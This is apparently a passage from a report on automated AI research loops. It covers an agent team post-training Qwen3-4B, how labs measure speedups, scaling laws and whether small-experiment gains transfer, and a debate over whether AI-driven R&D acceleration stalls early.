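PostTrainBench lets an agent produce a specialist model for each test. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which a single model had to improve at mathematics, logic, programming, knowledge, following instructions and multi-step action. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours, each with eight GPUs. They could use public data but no other model as a teacher, and they received no research advice. A fixed evaluator scored their models on six development tasks. The final test used six similar held-out tasks that the agents didn't know about.

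| | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Maker's instruct model | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Maker's reasoning model | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model matched the maker's instruct model overall, within the margin of error, and cost about $11,800 in GPU time and model use. It was much better at multi-step action but clearly worse at logic and mathematics. Much of the public data came from stronger models, so the agents drew on those models indirectly.

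The recipe had four stages, and the scores show the best result on the development tasks after each, measured with a shorter limit on answer length than in the table above:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on public examples: 49.7.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO: 61.7.
3. Merging several agents' models: 65.5.
4. Self-distillation, in which the model generates answers and then trains on the shortest correct ones: 66.1.

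These are all known methods, but one agent made an important change to the second stage. It noticed that its fine-tuned model often repeated the same text until it hit the length limit. This happened with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and which the evaluator required on five of the six tasks. Ordinary GRPO didn't fix the problem because it trains on randomly sampled answers, which rarely repeat in this way.

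The agent therefore generated a quarter of the training answers greedily. Suppose three sampled answers to a question score 1, 1 and 0, and a greedy one loops and scores 0. The average is 0.5, so GRPO makes the two correct answers more likely and the looping one less likely. On a small validation set, the number of loops fell from 86 to 18, and the other three agents soon copied the change. The invention is modest, but the agent came to it by reading the failed answers, and the overall score alone wouldn't have revealed the cause.

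For the third stage, the agents averaged the weights of several models and then moved further in the same direction:

new weights = base + f × (merged − base)

Setting f = 1 gives the ordinary merged model. One agent used f between 1.2 and 1.3, which improved logic but weakened knowledge somewhat. Merging needs no training, so the team could try many merges quickly.

### How laboratories measure speedups

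AI companies also test whether their models can speed up AI development, but their measures differ too much to compare the results directly.

Google has measured the effect on a real training run: AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Anthropic's system cards, which accompany its new models, include a more artificial test. Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and the measure is

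speedup = original running time ÷ new running time.

Anthropic treats a fourfold speedup as equal to four to eight hours of skilled human work, and its models passed that level in 2025. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the original program can be improved. Karpathy's 11% refers to a different measure, the time needed to reach a fixed level of quality, so it includes changes that help a model learn more from each step and changes that make each step faster.

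OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on a model's overall effect on research. To reach it, a model must have an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached this threshold. A model could make a training script run many times faster and still fall short, because an engineer also decides what to build and notices when a result is wrong.

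### Where recipe searches slow down

The first improvements to a recipe are much easier to find than later ones. Zhou and colleagues' agents reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. The agents mostly refined one approach. Within the first hour, all four had independently chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main data source, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. Two later attempts with different data scored lower, and the agents dropped each after one round of experiments. The other data may have been worse, but the main approach had already been refined over many rounds, so a new approach would probably have scored lower even if it had more potential.

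*TrainExplorer* tries to keep agents from committing early to one training strategy by having an agent select possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers before the search begins. Its agents switched to a different strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

Choices also interact, and agents often change several at once. If an agent adds data and changes the batch size in the same run and the score rises, it can't tell which change helped, or whether one of them hurt. *TrainExplorer* changes one component per round and compares the result with the version it came from. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 34.2 without this rule and 32.5 without the library. Like greedy selection, though, this rule can miss changes that help only together.

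Agents also build on improvements that aren't real. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined eight runs in which agents tried to train a small language model faster. Only 16% of the results that the agents read as improvements had actually beaten the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. Zhou and colleagues' agents were more careful from the second day on and re-tested 23 of their best models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores, though usually by less than a point.

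Training data is harder to judge than a numerical setting. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents were good at spotting examples with the wrong format, length or difficulty, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent noticed that some of the supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

The effects of a data choice may also appear only after a later stage of training. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared 11 agents with human-built solutions on six tasks. In pre-training, the three best agents trained smaller models than the human baseline and used fewer tokens. In another task, the agents chose a data mix for mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training, and were scored on the model after reinforcement learning. Five agents did worse than a mix with equal shares of every source, and four did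 worse than a control that skipped mid-training.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* describes a similar problem in post-training, where supervised fine-tuning is usually followed by reinforcement learning. A high score after the first stage didn't reliably predict a high score after the second, partly because fine-tuning scores can favour simple or uniform data. In some cases, the model with the better fine-tuning score ended up substantially worse. A loop that picks its data by fine-tuning score can therefore discard the best choice. To avoid this, it would have to run reinforcement learning on every serious candidate. In Zhou and colleagues' search, one such run typically took 1.6 hours on eight GPUs, followed by 26 minutes of evaluation.

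## From small experiments to full-size training runs

A loop sometimes has enough compute to put its best candidates through a later training stage, but almost never enough to train them at full size. One five-minute run of Karpathy's script takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations on an H100 working at 40% of its peak speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of today's largest models, takes about 800 million times as many. The loop therefore depends on scale transfer, meaning that an improvement found in small runs persists in much larger ones.

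### Scaling laws

Validation loss usually falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers describe the curve with a formula called a scaling law:

loss = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the compute for the whole training run. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much the model trains, because text is never fully predictable. The other term, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its level at C = 1, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as C grows.

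*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent α of 0.093 for a small modern Transformer. At this value, ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

A candidate that lowers A reduces the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size. A candidate that raises α improves relative to the baseline as compute grows, and one that lowers α gets worse relative to it.

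### Curves that cross

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loop tests everything at C = 1. The baseline's reducible loss follows 1.00 · C^(−0.10), and a candidate's follows 0.97 · C^(−0.09).

| Compute C | Baseline | Candidate | Candidate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 3% better |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.7% better |
| 21 | 0.738 | 0.738 | equal |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.641 | 1.6% worse |
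| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.423 | 6% worse |

The curves cross where C^0.01 = 1/0.97, or C ≈ 21. In the small test, the baseline needs 36% more compute than the candidate to reach the same loss. By C = 10,000, it needs 46% less compute than the candidate.

A test at C = 1 measures A and gives no information about α. Three candidates show how much this matters:

| Candidate | At C = 1 | At C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
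| 0.97 · C^(−0.09) | 3% better | 6% worse |
| 0.97 · C^(−0.11) | 3% better | 12% better |
| 1.03 · C^(−0.11) | 3% worse | 6% better |

The two candidates that start at 0.97 look identical in the small test, no matter how many times the loop repeats it. The candidate that starts at 1.03 would be an improvement at full size, but a greedy loop would throw it away.

Testing at a second size can reveal the difference if the measurements are precise enough. Between C = 1 and C = 10, the worsening candidate's lead shrinks by 2.3 percentage points. If the noise in each measured loss has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the noise in that change is about 0.6 points, so the trend is visible. If each loss had 1% noise, the noise in the change would be about 2 points, and the loop would need either repeat runs or a larger test.

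Testing a candidate at C = 1, 10 and 100 takes 111 units of compute, compared with 1 unit for testing it only at C = 1. For the roughly 700 changes that Karpathy's agent tried, the total would rise from 700 units to 77,700. Limiting the two larger runs to the 20 or so changes that helped would reduce the total to about 2,900 units, but it would miss any change that does worse at C = 1 and better at larger scales.

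### Changes that people proposed

Researchers have often found that a published improvement disappears in a different setup. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer in one codebase, mostly on a model with about 220 million weights. Most didn't help. The changes had worked for their inventors, so some of the failures probably came from the change of codebase rather than the change in model size.

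*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) describes a similar test of 20 newer changes at 1.2 billion weights. Only two passed a strict statistical test corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers then trained ten of the changes at 3 billion weights. For one of the two that had passed, training collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with each of three random seeds. A scaling law can't predict a collapse like this because its formula assumes that training remains stable.

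Optimizers provide the clearest evidence of gains that shrink with size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They measured

speedup = training text AdamW needs ÷ training text the other optimizer needs,

where both amounts are for reaching the same loss. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Against a carefully tuned AdamW, the best optimizers managed 1.4 times on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

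Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW, so Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately to compare them fairly. In a loop that starts from a poorly tuned script, a new optimizer could easily appear to produce a gain that a better learning rate would have provided.

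The amount of training text matters as well as model size. A common guideline, the Chinchilla ratio, is about 20 tokens per weight, but some developers use more than 50 times that. Muon, an optimizer that updates whole matrices of weights together, performed best at one to four times the guideline, while two others, Soap and Kron, did better at eight times. All three gave larger speedups with more text but smaller ones with larger models, so a loop that tests only short runs on small models could get both trends wrong.

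At 1.2 billion weights and 193 billion tokens, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on benchmarks, averaging 66.98% compared with AdamW's 67.15%. Scaling laws fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion weights. This would be a real example of crossing curves, but the prediction is uncertain because it extrapolates a small difference to a model almost six times as large. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, used a variant of Muon. This shows that Muon can work at full size, but not that AdamW would have done worse.

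### Recipes that loops found

Wen and colleagues also tested Lion, an optimizer that came from an automated search. Lion needed at most 5% more training text than AdamW and sometimes needed less. But it did worse relative to AdamW as models got larger, even though the search had screened its candidates on larger models.

Other results are mixed. Karpathy's improvements still helped on a model with twice as many layers, and the attention design CFDN kept its lead when its developers trained a larger version with about 40 times the compute. But the design that led early in ASI-Arch didn't stay ahead in larger models, and the effects of three settings in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* reversed. A 40-fold increase in compute is a useful test, but the gap between a five-minute experiment and a full-size run is far larger.

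Some improvements avoid the problem. AlphaEvolve timed its kernel for Gemini on real matrix shapes, so nobody had to extrapolate from a small model.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Small tests can also underestimate an improvement. Gundlach and colleagues studied the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same loss. The gain grew with scale:

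| Where they compared the two | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Small models, at a reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times |
| Small models, at a reducible loss of 2.5 | 29 times |
| Training budgets of 2017, extrapolated | 77 times |
| Training budgets of 2023, extrapolated | 352 times |

The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text, two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

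The smaller changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position, gave about the same proportional gain at every size. This is encouraging for loops, because such a gain found on a small model should transfer to a larger one. But the gains overlapped, so the combined changes achieved a 7.9-times improvement over the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate estimates. A loop that multiplies the separate gains in its log could overestimate their total in the same way.

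The large figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million weights and the extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude of compute. Even Wen and colleagues' smallest models were several times larger, which may be why they saw optimizer gains shrink and Gundlach and colleagues didn't.

A loop that ran only small tests would probably still have chosen the Transformer, since it was already far ahead in those tests. A change that hurts small models but helps large ones is a harder case. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't demonstrate an example.

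### Ladders, fitted curves and rules for settings

The usual safeguard is a ladder of model sizes, in which each promising candidate trains at several scales alongside the baseline. This reveals curves that cross within the tested range, but not a crossing or collapse above the largest size tested, such as the one at 3 billion weights. It also doesn't help candidates that the loop rejected at the smallest size.

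Researchers can extend a ladder by fitting a scaling law to its results and comparing the predicted losses at full size. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the fit. Over an 800-million-fold increase in compute, a difference of 0.001 in the exponent α changes the ratio of two reducible losses by 2%, which is as large as many of the improvements that a loop finds.

In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, fitted scaling laws and recommended using most extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. The Chinchilla study in 2022 found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the 2020 error partly to using small models, leaving some weights out of the model-size count, and using a learning-rate warm-up of fixed length. The two recommendations perform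 almost equally well at the scales the 2020 team tested, but diverge at larger ones.

A fitted loss curve also covers only pre-training. Kaplan now makes this point himself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pre-training loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting a model's strength, but describes its limits. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows one of them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the index:

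| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning. A loop that selected pre-training recipes by loss would choose GPT-4.5's over o3's, although o3 is the more capable model. That may still be the right choice for pre-training, since GPT-4.5 might also have improved a lot with the same reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

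The best learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Some parameterizations, which are rules for how initial weights and learning rates depend on a network's size, aim to let settings tuned on a small model work on a large one. Wen and colleagues credit the "tensor programs" papers with this approach. If a layer becomes twice as wide, each of its outputs adds up twice as many inputs, so the same change to every weight changes the output about twice as much. Halving that layer's learning rate cancels this effect. If the best rate is 0.01 at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.000625 at a width of 4,096, without another search.

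A rule for width doesn't determine how settings should change with the length of training. Wen and colleagues instead fitted a formula to the best settings from 12 combinations of model size and training text:

setting = a · N^(−p) · D^(−q) + b

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are fitted constants. At 1.2 billion weights, the predicted settings for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. Predicting settings this way makes comparisons fairer, but each optimizer needed its own fit, so a loop that invents new optimizers would need a new fit for each one. Good settings keep poor tuning from obscuring whether a candidate helps, but they don't guarantee that it still helps at larger scale.

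### Can research labour replace compute?

Language models can supply far more ideas and code than human researchers, but the compute for experiments still costs money. Whether automated research stalls early depends partly on how well extra labour can make up for limited compute.

One simple model, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt and used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is

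rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 · K^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute for research. With fixed compute, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. More labour always helps, though by less and less.

Economists often use a more general formula that allows for a ceiling:

rate of progress ∝ (0.55 · L^ρ + 0.45 · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. When σ is below 1, progress has a limit no matter how much labour is available. The table shows the rate of progress for fixed compute, relative to the starting rate. The three values of σ are illustrative, not measured.

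| Research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 44.7 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 24.4 | 2.2 |

With σ = 0.5, automation would soon reach a limit of just over twice the original speed, while with σ = 0.8 the limit would be high enough to allow a dramatic acceleration first. The elasticity may also change as models improve, because a model that chooses experiments well, as the best ones did in *TasteVal*, can use judgement in place of some of the compute and get the same result.

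### The case for an early stall

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable discoveries need large experiments. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent steady progress in methods may have come from using the same methods at larger scales. That part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Loops could still use small models to find improvements that help equally at every scale, but in the experiments these raised compute efficiency less than tenfold in total. The experiments didn't cover better training data, which could be an important exception.

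Adding more agents wouldn't solve this problem. If a thousand agents each propose a change that might help only at full size, a company that can afford three full-size runs can test only three of those changes. The agents would have to predict which changes scale well, but there are few examples to train them on, and producing more takes a lot of compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the basic argument but expects the effect to be small. Davidson uses the ratio

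r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

In many models, progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1, even with fixed hardware, and fades if r is below 1. Growth in compute can inflate the numerator of r. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. But if the company tests the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5 times.

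Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these gains, so holding compute fixed lowers r by about a quarter in this example. This correction is modest if r is 2, but it would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9 and reverse the prediction. Davidson wants companies to publish the real figures because outsiders can't calculate the correction without them.

### The case against an early stall

Methods have been improving quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a given capability would need only a sixth of the compute a year later. To compare models that took different tests, they fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to the formula

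score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a · (capability − difficulty))),

where a describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If efficiency keeps growing this fast, a laboratory with fixed compute could run more experiments each year at any given level of capability. It would still have trouble testing ideas at the frontier if the frontier continued to use most of its compute.

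*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Kaplan, algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

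If full-size runs are smaller than outsiders thought, so is the gap between them and small experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. The compute for one final run is a poor measure of how much the company used to find the training recipe.

The most direct evidence against an early stall comes from a study of research at Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further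 acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence it had found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

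The acceleration also has other possible explanations. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still weak. Anthropic may have had the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning about a year later.

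Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a doubling is too small to rule out an early ceiling. In the table above, ten times the labour at least doubles the rate of progress for every value of σ, including the one where progress then almost stops accelerating. A company could learn more by keeping its research compute fixed for several months while adding AI labour, then testing the resulting recipes at both the old and new training scales.
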